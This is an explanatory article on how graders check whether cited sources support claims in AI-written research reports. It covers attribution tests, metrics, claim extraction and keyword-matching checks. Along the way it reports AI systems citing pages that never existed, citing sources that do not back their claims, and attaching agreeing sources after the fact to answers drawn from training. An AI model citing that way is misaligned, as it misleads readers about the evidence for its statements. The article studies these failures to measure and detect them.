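# Checking whether cited evidence supports a model-written report: keyword matching, paraphrase and misleading quotations

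## What it means for evidence to support a claim

Automated citation checking uses software to decide whether the sources cited in a text support its statements. The demand for it comes largely from deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Few readers open every link in such a report, so researchers and developers use a second program to check each statement against its cited source. Any such program is a grader, whether it counts words or runs a large language model. The field is young. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, collected 134 papers on generating text with traceable evidence, and 96 of them date from 2024.

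A claim is a statement in the report that someone can check, usually one sentence or one fact inside a sentence. Evidence is the source text offered for it, which can be a whole page, a passage or a quoted snippet. The citation is the marker that links the two. Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite single sentences, so someone usually has to find the relevant lines before a judge can decide whether they support the claim.

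### The "according to" test

The standard starting point is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed for text written by language models in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A sentence *s* is attributable to a source passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The sentence to check is that he was 25 when the album came out. The passage doesn't state his age, but anyone can work it out from the dates, so the sentence is attributable.

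Many sentences, such as "He was 25 years old", can't be checked until a reader fills in what came before. AIS therefore applies the test to a full paraphrase with the same truth conditions, which linguists call an explicature: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Annotators first decide whether they can understand the sentence with the source hidden, because otherwise they tend to fill in missing information from the source. Then they see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the sentence. The sentence fails if any part is unsupported, or if it has misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail.

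As a working definition, evidence supports a claim when a reader who accepts the evidence, read in its context, has sufficient reason to accept every part of the claim. What counts as sufficient depends on what the reader already knows. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the cinema version. Probably no definition could settle all such cases in advance.

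### A water-filter study

An invented example makes the cases easier to compare. Suppose a study of a household water filter contains these three sentences:

> The filter removed 90% of lead from tap water in laboratory conditions. It did not reduce nitrate. Performance in homes has not been tested.

Five lines from model-written reports cite it:

- (A) "The filter removed 90% of lead from tap water in laboratory conditions."
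- (B) "Nine-tenths of the lead was taken out in lab tests."
- (C) "The filter removed 90% of nitrate from tap water in laboratory conditions."
- (D) "The filter makes home water safe", with the genuine quote "removed 90% of lead from tap water".
- (E) "The filter cuts lead by 90% in homes."

The study supports A, which copies it. It also supports B, which rewords it, provided the lines around B make clear that the filter removed the metal. C differs from A by one word and contradicts the study's second sentence. D relies on a quotation that does appear in the study, but removing most of one metal in a laboratory does not make water safe. E has the right metal and the right figure but the wrong place. The study does not contradict E, which may be true, but it provides no reason to believe E, and its third sentence cautions against that inference.

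Whether a source supports a claim can depend on how much of the source counts as evidence. If the report cited only the snippet from line D, a reader might well accept line E, but not after reading the source's next three words, "in laboratory conditions". This is why the definition includes "read in its context". Some protocols count less of the source as evidence. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which deals with auditing AI agents that use tools, annotators judge the cited span alone. If the span cannot resolve the claim, they mark the claim unsupported, whatever other documents might establish. This rule penalises insufficient evidence, but by itself it does not catch a span that looks sufficient only because somebody cut it short.

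C and E also fail in different ways, since the source refutes one and leaves the other open. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims made in peer reviews, labels such cases separately, as "not supported" and "not determined". *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, labels both "not fully supported". The second scheme is enough for deciding whether to rely on a citation, because neither kind of evidence gives a reason to accept the claim.

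Partial support is harder to classify. *Peerify* gives the example of a reviewer who says that a method beats all baselines when the paper shows that it beats most of them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gave such cases half credit in a 2024 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search systems on shared tasks. They would get no credit under a definition that requires the evidence to support every part of the claim.

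### Truth, relevance and use

Support is a relation between a claim and the text of its cited source, and a claim can be true without it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on investment research, records a report that put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources confirm the figure, but a search of a web archive showed that the cited page had never existed, so it could not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats a source that does not exist and a source that does not back the claim as separate failures. A grader that never fetches the cited page may miss that the source does not exist.

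A source can also support a false claim. If the laboratory's lead meter was faulty, line A is false, but the study still supports it. Rashkin and colleagues openly accept this, treating the source as a given reference and leaving its quality to other measures. This approach is sensible, but it needs those other measures to exist. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

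It is easier to cite a page on the right topic than one that supports the claim, and relevance is easily mistaken for support. Another report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* claimed that the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited on that investigation gave the closing date as 3 November. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models. Depending on the model, 80.7% to 95.7% of citations led to a page on the right topic, while 38.9% to 76.8% led to a page that supported the claim.

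A source can support a statement even if the model didn't use it to write that statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages fetched by a search. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call it faithful if, in addition, the document was among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then attach a retrieved document that happens to agree. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and on the page it looks exactly like a faithful one. A model could also use a source that doesn't support its statement, for example by reading the filter study, generalising from it and writing line E.

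Wallat and colleagues tested for unfaithful citations by taking short phrases, typically two to four tokens long, from a model's cited answers, appending them to other documents and running the question again. The model, Command R+, cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when it was a random one and in 57% when it was one judged relevant but previously uncited. The 57% figure is often quoted as a general rate, but it applies only to those relevant documents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control run in which they planted nothing. On three datasets built from Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims; on web text it did so for 3%. In one case, four planted words moved a citation about Heath Ledger's role as the Joker from his biography to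 the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. They also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might cite the doctored one because it is following that instruction, since the passage now contains the claim's words.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead, by swapping internal activations between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document. In the one 8-billion-parameter model they examined, the decision to cite leaned heavily on shallow cues such as the same name occurring in both question and document. Their argument about method matters more for graders. A program that compares finished text with a source can establish whether the source could support the claim. It cannot establish whether the source caused it. A reader who wants to know if line A is safe to repeat needs only the first; someone auditing how the model works needs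 the second.

Papers define "faithfulness" differently. Wallat and colleagues use it to mean causal use of the source, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* uses it to mean only that the source supports the claim. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define it as being accurate, reliable and aligned with "the ground truth or source material", which combines truth with support. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

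### How evidence fails

Several of the ways in which evidence falls short are older than AI. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, compared findings in scientific papers with news stories and tweets about them, and tracked changes in causality, certainty and generality. In one of their pairs, a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting turned into a statement that parents who talk to kids about weight could cause eating disorders. The scope grew and the correlation became a cause, while the word "could" made the sentence less certain than the original. A rubric in *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), written for claims that AI systems draw from data, penalises similar shifts and adds the neglect of important negative results. With the failures peculiar to quotation, the list comes to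 seven:

- Invented quote: the quoted words do not occur in the source, as with "removed 99% of lead".
- Unsupported addition: the claim contains a fact with no basis in the source, such as the nitrate figure in line C.
- Inflated strength: a stronger verb or greater certainty replaces the original, as in "the filter eliminates lead".
- Inflated scope: a finding from one setting becomes a finding about others, as in line E.
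- Association stated as cause: a survey in which filter owners report fewer illnesses becomes "the filter prevents illness".
- Quotation out of context: the words are genuine, but the text around them would change the reading, as in line D.
- Selective citation: the report cites the lead result as proof that the filter cleans water and leaves out the nitrate result.

The types of failure overlap. Line D takes a quotation out of context and also overstates both strength and scope, so any count of failures by type depends on the rules for assigning failures to types.

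### Counting a grader's mistakes

Researchers score a grader against gold labels, which are human verdicts on whether the evidence supports the claim. The grader makes a false acceptance when it passes evidence that does not support the claim, such as line D, and a false rejection when it rejects evidence that does, such as line B.

A grader can wrongly reject a claim because its input cuts off part of the cited passage. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways of answering questions from research papers, reports 14 claims that both annotators called supported and the first version of the grader called unsupported. All 14 cited a passage that exceeded the grader's input limit. In 13 of them, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the cutoff. After the fault was corrected, the grader called 10 of the 14 supported and 4 partially supported.

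Here is an invented grader's record on 100 claims, of which the human annotators judged 80 supported:

| Gold label | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Recall on supported claims is the share of them that the grader passes: 72/80 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it fails: 10/20 = 0.50. Precision is the share of passed claims that deserved to pass: 72/82 = 0.88. F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean:

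$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.88 \times 0.90}{0.88 + 0.90} = 0.89$$

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. The grader and the annotators agree on 72 + 10 = 82 claims, so observed agreement is 0.82. Two judges who passed 80% and 82% of claims at random would agree on a share of 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.692. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the grader covers:

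$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.692}{1 - 0.692} = 0.42$$

A grader that passes everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89, the same F1 as before, although it never catches a bad citation. F1 on the supported class doesn't reflect this failure because it leaves out correct rejections. Specificity and kappa both drop to 0. When most claims are supported, as they often are (74% of the 560 claims labelled for *VeriTrail*), F1 alone can make a useless grader look respectable.

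Kappa is better, but it can also make a grader look more reliable than it is. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* counts a grader as validated only if it reaches 70% agreement with the annotators and a kappa of 0.40. This rule is more careful than a single threshold, but the grader in the table would satisfy it while accepting half of the unsupported claims, so specificity has to be reported separately. Thakur and colleagues use "recall" to mean the share of an answer's sentences that are supported by their citations, which describes the report rather than the grader.

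All of these figures depend on the quality of the gold labels. Pairs of annotators trained by Rashkin and colleagues agreed on 88% to 92% of AIS judgments. When two of the researchers labelled a small sample, they were stricter than the annotators, mostly on vague cases. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested a language model on 70 pairs of clinical claims and verbatim quotes, sorted into three classes. The model agreed with two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.86 for one and 0.81 for the other, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. Both annotators also accepted all 30 pairs that the model had called fully supported, so its errors about full support were all false rejections. However, the study selected the pairs by the model's verdicts, so the counts do not carry over to an ordinary mix of claims.

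In the TREC data, human judges and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 56% of the pairs that the humans had labelled from scratch, again using three classes. An independent person then re-read 537 sampled pairs and, in one comparison, agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original human judge (kappa 0.07). Some apparent grader errors in such data must therefore be annotator errors.

Some disagreement about whether evidence supports a claim comes from differences in strictness rather than error. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, three annotators labelled the same 105 claims. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, one annotator chose "supported" where the other chose "partially supported". The strictest annotator labelled only 24.8% of claims "supported", far fewer than the other two. If a grader accepted the same claims as one of the lenient annotators,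 many of those acceptances would count as false when scored against the strictest annotator's labels.

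## Breaking a report into claims and fetching the cited sources

Before a grader can judge a report, a program has to turn it into pairs, each with one claim and the text cited to support it. The program finds the citations, splits the prose into claims, works out which claims each citation covers, downloads the cited page and picks the part to show the grader. A mistake at any step gives the grader a faulty pair, and even a perfect grader can then return the wrong verdict on the report.

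### Finding citations and splitting sentences

Language models often write reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses punctuation to mark headings, links and notes. Onweller and colleagues parse these reports with ordinary code rather than a language model. Their parser evens out the spacing, deletes blocks of program code and builds a tree of the document's parts. It then collects numbered references, footnotes, links and bare web addresses from the tree, expanding a range such as "1–3" into three references and merging duplicates. The same report always produces the same pairs, which makes scores easier to reproduce. Any such parser misses citations in a form it has no rule for, so they are left out of the count.

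*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that asks AI systems to write literature surveys on 100 topics. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, to list every statement that carries a link and record the page behind the link. A language model can handle unusual formats, but it may also skip a statement.

How finely a report is split into claims affects its score. Suppose a report on the water filter reads "In laboratory tests the filter removed 90% of lead and 90% of nitrate" and cites the study, which supports only one of the two figures. The sentence scores 0% if it is checked as a single claim and 50% if it is split into two. *ReportBench* gives a real example in which OpenAI's Deep Research described a reward scheme for training models to write database queries and credited it to "Kulkarni et al." The cited paper does describe such a scheme, but none of its authors is named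 Kulkarni. A finer split would have separated the description from the wrong name.

Splitting a sentence into claims can drop a condition that applies to the whole sentence. Line E, "The filter cuts lead by 90% in homes", is unsupported, but if the splitter turns it into "The filter cuts lead by 90%" and "People use the filter in homes", a lenient grader may pass both.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, uses a language model to split each report into single facts. The model receives the whole report but extracts claims from only 10 or 20 sentences at a time. To test this step, annotators split two reports by hand into 728 claims. Working 20 sentences at a time, GPT-5-mini covered 91% of the human claims but produced only 5.2 claims per paragraph, compared with the annotators' 7.2. Coverage can be high despite the lower count because a human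 claim counts as covered if its content appears anywhere in the model's claims for that passage. A claim that merges two facts therefore earns full credit for coverage, but the grader can only pass or fail it as a whole.

The program also has to replace pronouns with the things they refer to, as the AIS test requires, before it can check a sentence such as "It did not reduce nitrate". The annotators for *DEER* did this, and the model gets the full report so that it can do the same. Onweller and colleagues describe no such step. Their grader receives the sentence with the citation marker removed and scores uncertain cases as unsupported, so an unclear pronoun can make it reject a supported claim. If the cited page compares several filters, the grader might match "it" to the wrong one and pass a claim that should fail.

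### Which sentences a citation covers

Writers often put one citation at the end of a passage and leave readers to work out how far back it reaches. Onweller and colleagues use a fixed rule: a citation at the end of a passage applies to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Consider this invented paragraph:

> Household filters vary widely in price. Most need a new cartridge every few months. The filter removed 90% of lead from tap water in laboratory conditions (filter study).

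The rule assigns the study to all three sentences. Only the last one passes, so the paragraph scores 33%. The grader correctly finds nothing about prices or cartridges in the study, but few readers would think the citation was meant to cover them. The rule works when several sentences summarise one source, which Onweller and colleagues consider common among language models. They don't report how often the rule assigns a citation correctly.

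A rule that checks only sentences with their own citation has the opposite problem. If a report cites the study for the lead result and continues "It therefore makes home water safe", the rule skips the second sentence, which most needs checking.

*DEER* tries to recover the missing links. Its model sorts each claim into one of six types. It may have a citation in the same sentence, depend on one in the same section or depend on one in an earlier section. Otherwise it restates the report's own content, needs no citation, or needs one but has no identifiable source. Only the types with a citation, direct or traceable, go on to the support check. For a sentence $s_i$, the model identifies the set $R(s_i)$ of earlier sentences on which it depends. If $C(s)$ is the set of citations in a sentence, the sources to check are

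$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k).$$

The sentence "It therefore makes home water safe" has no citation of its own, so $C(s_i)$ is empty. It depends on the sentence about lead, so it inherits the citation to the filter study and can now fail the check.

Han and colleagues compared this tracing with a simpler method that collects every citation within a window around the claim. On 131 uncited claims, tracing had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.74. A window of size 5 had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.80, while a window of size 15 had a precision of only 0.56 and a recall of 0.93. Tracing was therefore only slightly more precise than the small window. The comparison left out every claim whose type the model had got wrong, and the model's F1 for assigning types was only 68%.

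The prompt for this step includes an odd example, in which a cited sentence states that urban green spaces can lower air temperature by up to 2 °C and the next sentence is "This is crucial." The model is supposed to treat the second sentence as a claim that the first sentence's citation supports. But a study can measure a drop in temperature without calling it crucial, and a strict grader would then mark the report down for ordinary commentary.

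For statements without citations, Li and colleagues discard common knowledge and anything the references already support, then ask two web-connected models to check each remaining statement three times and take a majority of the six verdicts. This measures whether a statement is true, whereas their check of cited statements measures whether the source supports it. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 96% on its uncited statements and 79% on its cited ones, but because the checks differ, these scores do not show that it writes better without sources.

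### Comparing every statement with every source

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of nine public AI search and research services, test each statement against all the sources that the answer lists. A language model splits the answer into statements and marks which of them are relevant to the user's question. The program then builds two grids with one row per statement and one column per source. In the citation grid $C$, a cell contains 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support grid $S$, it contains 1 if a language model judges that the source supports the statement. Two scores come from the overlap:

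$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}.$$

In the worked example, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations point to a source that supports the statement, so accuracy is 4/7. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10. Six of the statements are relevant to the question, and no source supports one of those six, so the rate of unsupported statements is 1/6.

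With both grids, an auditor can tell a misplaced citation from missing evidence. If a report cites a plumbing guide for line A but lists the filter study elsewhere in its sources, the citation is inaccurate, but the filter study still supports the statement. A program that checks only the cited pair would record a failure without detecting that the right source was already listed.

The method requires many model judgments, about 80,000 for the audit. On 100 pairs that people also labelled, the model's verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.62. The grid also treats each source separately. Suppose a report states that the filter removed 90% of lead in laboratory tests and costs £40, citing the study for the lead and a shop's page for the price. Neither page supports the whole sentence, so both cells contain 0, even though the two pages together support it.

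Choices made before any judging can also distort the results. In the deep research modes, citation accuracy ranged from 50% for Gemini (40% in the paper's text) to 79% for GPT-5. Perplexity's was 58%, yet no listed source supported 97.5% of its relevant statements. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the model had marked most of the accurately cited statements as irrelevant to the question. The filter kept only 22.5% of Perplexity's statements, so the unsupported rate covers less than a quarter of what the service wrote.

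### When the page does not load

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of their URLs, because of paywalls or missing pages, and left those sources out of the calculation. This choice affects the support rate. For example, a report might have 100 citations, of which 60 are supported, 25 are unsupported and 15 lead to pages that do not load. The support rate is 60/85, or 71%, if the program leaves out the 15, and 60% if it counts them as failures.

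When Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a nonexistent page about monitoring crowds on buses, Li and colleagues counted the citation as a failure. That citation deserved to fail, but a grader that fails every page it cannot fetch will also fail genuine pages that block automated visitors. *DEER* records "error" as a separate verdict, but its main factuality score divides the number of supported claims by all checkable claims, so by that formula an unreachable page still lowers the score.

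Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten AI models with web search. The models cited 396,670 distinct addresses. The researchers' program, which obeyed each website's rules for automated visitors, retrieved only 58.3% of them. Those pages accounted for 63.2% of all citations. Failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block bots.

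Seo and colleagues argue that their failure rates are lower bounds, because the missing pages are of the types most likely to cause problems. This is plausible for the rate of unsuitable sources, but it doesn't follow for the rate of unsupported claims, since a model can report a forum post accurately. In their data, models that chose less suitable sources tended to represent them more faithfully, so including the missing pages might have raised the support rate.

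A page that loads can still give the grader bad text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues inspected about 100 downloads and found menus and advertisements mixed in with the content, though they judged the overall quality satisfactory. PDF files are worse for checks that need an exact match, because errors in the extracted text can make a genuine quotation fail (*ResearchQA*, 2026).

### Choosing what the grader reads

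Long pages are expensive to judge, so many programs give the grader only part of the text. In *ReportBench*, GPT-4o finds the passage most relevant to the statement, then compares the two in a separate step. If the search picks the wrong passage, the comparison can reject a claim that the page supports elsewhere. The search can also pick a passage that makes a claim look better supported than it is. For line E, the closest match in the filter study is the sentence about lead, and a grader given only that sentence would miss the warning two sentences later that nobody has tested the filter in homes. Li and colleagues keep the output of every step, so a person can at least see which passage the grader read.

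Han and colleagues compared giving the grader the whole cited page with giving it only selected passages. To select passages, they cut each page into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), ranked the chunks by similarity to the claim and gave the grader the top two. Selection cut the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $3.46 to $0.95 but lowered F1 from 91.6% to 87.3%. In an appendix they write that selection maintains or improves accuracy, which this comparison contradicts.

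Even the higher F1 is less impressive than it looks, because the test set had 82 supported claims and only 5 unsupported ones. A grader that accepted everything would have an F1 of 97%. With passage selection, the grader was right on 77% of these 87 claims, so it made about 20 errors. At most 5 of those can be false acceptances, so it must have rejected at least 15 supported claims. The grader did better, at 88.5%, on a second set that included claims with negated meanings or changed numbers.

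The crudest way to shorten a page is to keep only the beginning. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that this can make the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is.

### Working links, relevant pages and weak support

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models, 11 closed frontier models and three open-source ones, on 130 queries from two existing benchmarks for research agents. Each model searched the web and wrote a cited report. The program then ran three yes-or-no checks on every pair of claim and citation: whether the cited page loaded (the link check), whether it covered the same topic as the claim (the relevance check), and whether it backed the claim's specific facts (the support check). A language model made the last two judgments. A claim failed the support check if the page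 contradicted it, omitted it or left the matter uncertain.

More than 94% of the frontier models' links worked, so dead links explain little of the gap between relevance and support. Relevance was above 80%, while support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and its relevance was 94%, but its support was 48%. The open-source models often failed at an earlier step, producing a cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries.

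The published text doesn't show how much of the gap between relevance and support comes from the models and how much from the pipeline. The relevance check cuts the page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The description of the support check neither mentions a cut nor rules one out. The paper's pseudocode passes the same page content to both checks, which would fit either a cut inside the relevance check alone or a single cut before both.

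Cutting pages short would produce much the same pattern as the one they found. The opening of a page usually reveals its topic, but a particular figure may appear thousands of words later, so relevance would stay high and support would fall even if every claim were accurate. Applying a closing citation to all the uncited sentences before it could have a similar effect, since those sentences usually share the page's topic but may take their facts from elsewhere.

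Onweller and colleagues calibrated the support check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which might have exposed a severe fault, but they don't report how often the check agreed with the human reviewers. The number of queries is also unclear. Every success rate in their results is a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, which fits 30 queries per model but not 130. The finding that support is much weaker than relevance is believable, and other studies suggest the same, but the range of 39% to 77% is too uncertain to quote as the rate at which frontier models cite accurately.

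### Does more searching make citations worse?

In a further experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls, such as web searches, an agent could make for each report. They tried seven limits with two models and measured the share of claims that passed the support check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
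| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22. The average drop, given in the abstract as "approximately 42%", is also in percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, where a model that has to combine more sources is more likely to cite the wrong one for a fact.

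That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other causes. An agent that has read more pages can write a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support than general statements. A longer report may also contain more uncited sentences that the backward rule would include, and more facts from deep inside long pages, which truncation would remove. Truncating pages at a fixed length could lower every score without producing a trend, so truncation explains the decline only if deeper searching changes what the models cite.

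The starting scores may also be imprecise, because Onweller and colleagues don't report how many claims they judged at each limit. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could come from as few as 14 claims (11 passes), and Claude Opus 4.6's 80.0% from as few as 5 (4 passes). With counts that small, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 52% to 92% for GPT-5.4 and from about 38% to 96% for Claude Opus 4.6.

GPT-5.4's score falls by 62 points in total. It loses 53 of them in the steps from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150, and only 9 between 10 and 100. Its score at 150 calls is also hard to reconcile with the main test, in which frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in that test, higher than any of its scores here at 10 calls or more. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% in the main test, close to its results at the higher limits.

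Claude Opus 4.6's decline is therefore the better evidence for an effect of search depth, although it is the smaller one. Its score falls at almost every step, and it still drops by 16 points without the doubtful first row. Testing whether overload is the cause would require varying the amount of searching while keeping the number and detail of the claims fixed.

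## Keyword, similarity and verbatim-quote checks

The simplest graders compare a claim and its evidence as strings of characters, sets of words or lists of numbers, without checking whether the evidence gives a reader reason to accept the claim. Developers use them because they are fast and cost almost nothing to run, and because claims often share words with the sources that support them. However, these graders can accept a false claim that shares nearly all its words with the source, or reject a true claim that shares almost none.

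### Counting shared words

A required-keyword check uses a list of terms, such as the names and numbers in the claim, and passes the pair if the evidence contains all of them. The filter study gives the figure as "90%", so the check catches a report that gives it as 99%. It also rejects line B, which has "Nine-tenths" instead of "90%".

Content-word recall gives partial credit. The program deletes stop words such as "the", "of" and "was", then counts how many of the claim's remaining words occur in the evidence. If $W(c)$ and $W(e)$ are the sets of content words in the claim and the evidence,

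$$\text{recall}(c,e)=\frac{|W(c)\cap W(e)|}{|W(c)|}.$$

Line C has eight content words: filter, removed, 90%, nitrate, tap, water, laboratory and conditions. All eight occur in the study ("nitrate" is in its second sentence), so line C scores 8/8 even though it is false. Line B, which is true, has five content words: nine-tenths, lead, taken, lab and tests. Only "lead" occurs in the study, so line B scores 1/5.

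Jaccard overlap divides the shared words by all the distinct words in either text:

$$J(c,e)=\frac{|W(c)\cap W(e)|}{|W(c)\cup W(e)|}.$$

A long page lowers this score even when the claim is a sentence copied from it, so it makes more sense to compare the claim with one sentence at a time.

Neither measure depends on word order. Edit distance does: it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The standard algorithm fills in a table in which $D(i,j)$ is the cost of turning the first $i$ words of the claim into the first $j$ words of the evidence:

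$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+[c_i\neq e_j]\}.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they match. Dividing the final distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Turning line C into the study's first sentence takes one substitution in twelve words, so their similarity is 0.92.

This table gives all three scores for the five lines, with recall measured against the whole study and the other two against its first sentence:

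| Line | Does the study support it? | Content-word recall | Jaccard overlap | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C (nitrate) | No | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| E (in homes) | No | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| D (safe water) | No | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| B (paraphrase) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

On every measure, one supported line scores highest and the other, B, scores lowest, so any threshold low enough to accept B also accepts C, D and E. A thesaurus that matched "nine-tenths" with "90%", "lab" with "laboratory", and so on could raise B's recall to 5/5, but C's would still be 8/8. If the stop list includes "not", the check ignores the negation, and "The filter has not removed lead" scores 3/3.

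The problem also appears in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence for and against them, where supporting and refuting passages overlap almost equally with the claim.

### Ranking passages with BM25

Shared words are much better at finding a passage than at judging it. BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, scores each passage by how often it contains the claim's words, how rare those words are in the collection and how long the passage is. A common form is

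$$\text{BM25}(c,p)=\sum_{t\in c}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,p}\,(k+1)}{f_{t,p}+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages, $n_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, $f_{t,p}$ the count of $t$ in passage $p$, $|p|$ the passage's length and $L$ the average length. The constants $k$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. With typical settings of 1.2 and 0.75, and with each sentence of the filter study as a separate passage, the scores are:

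| Line | Sentence 1 (90% of lead) | Sentence 2 (no effect on nitrate) | Sentence 3 (no tests in homes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5.10 | 1.26 | 0 |
| E | 2.19 | 0 | 1.12 |

Keyword matching finds the right sentence for line B through the single word "lead". A ranking only has to put the best passage ahead of the others, so a low score does no harm. The scores would be a poor test of whether a line is true, since the false line C outscores the true line B seven to one.

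The table also shows why a program should keep more than one passage. The sentence that contradicts C ranks second, as does the one that cautions against E. Stemming is a sensible improvement, but even it can upset the order. It reduces "tests" and "tested" to the same root, which gives line B a match in the short third sentence and moves that sentence to the top.

Some systems use a language model to retrieve sentences from the source. According to *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which describes one such system for citation checking, BM25 cannot directly represent the relations between the words of a claim. But a language model may shorten or reword the sentences it retrieves, so the system matches each returned sentence to a real one in the source. It looks for an identical string after standardizing the formatting and, if there is none, for a case where one string contains the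 other.

### Where the near-copies come from

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that, like line C and its source, share most or all of their words. Some pairs have the same meaning and some don't. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so any measure that ignores word order gives them a perfect score.

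To make such pairs, the program labelled each word in a real sentence by type, such as place name or adjective, and swapped words of the same type. It kept a new sentence only if a language model rated it nearly as probable as the original, which removed most of the nonsense. Swapping usually changed the meaning, so Zhang and colleagues balanced these pairs with others made by translating sentences into German and back, which usually preserved the meaning. Five people judged each pair.

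After training on ordinary question pairs from the website Quora, BERT, a leading language model at the time, had over 90% accuracy on such pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs were true paraphrases, so a program that called every pair a paraphrase would have done almost as well. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 85%. A model that received only the set of words did not learn from the same examples, because its input lacked the information it needed.

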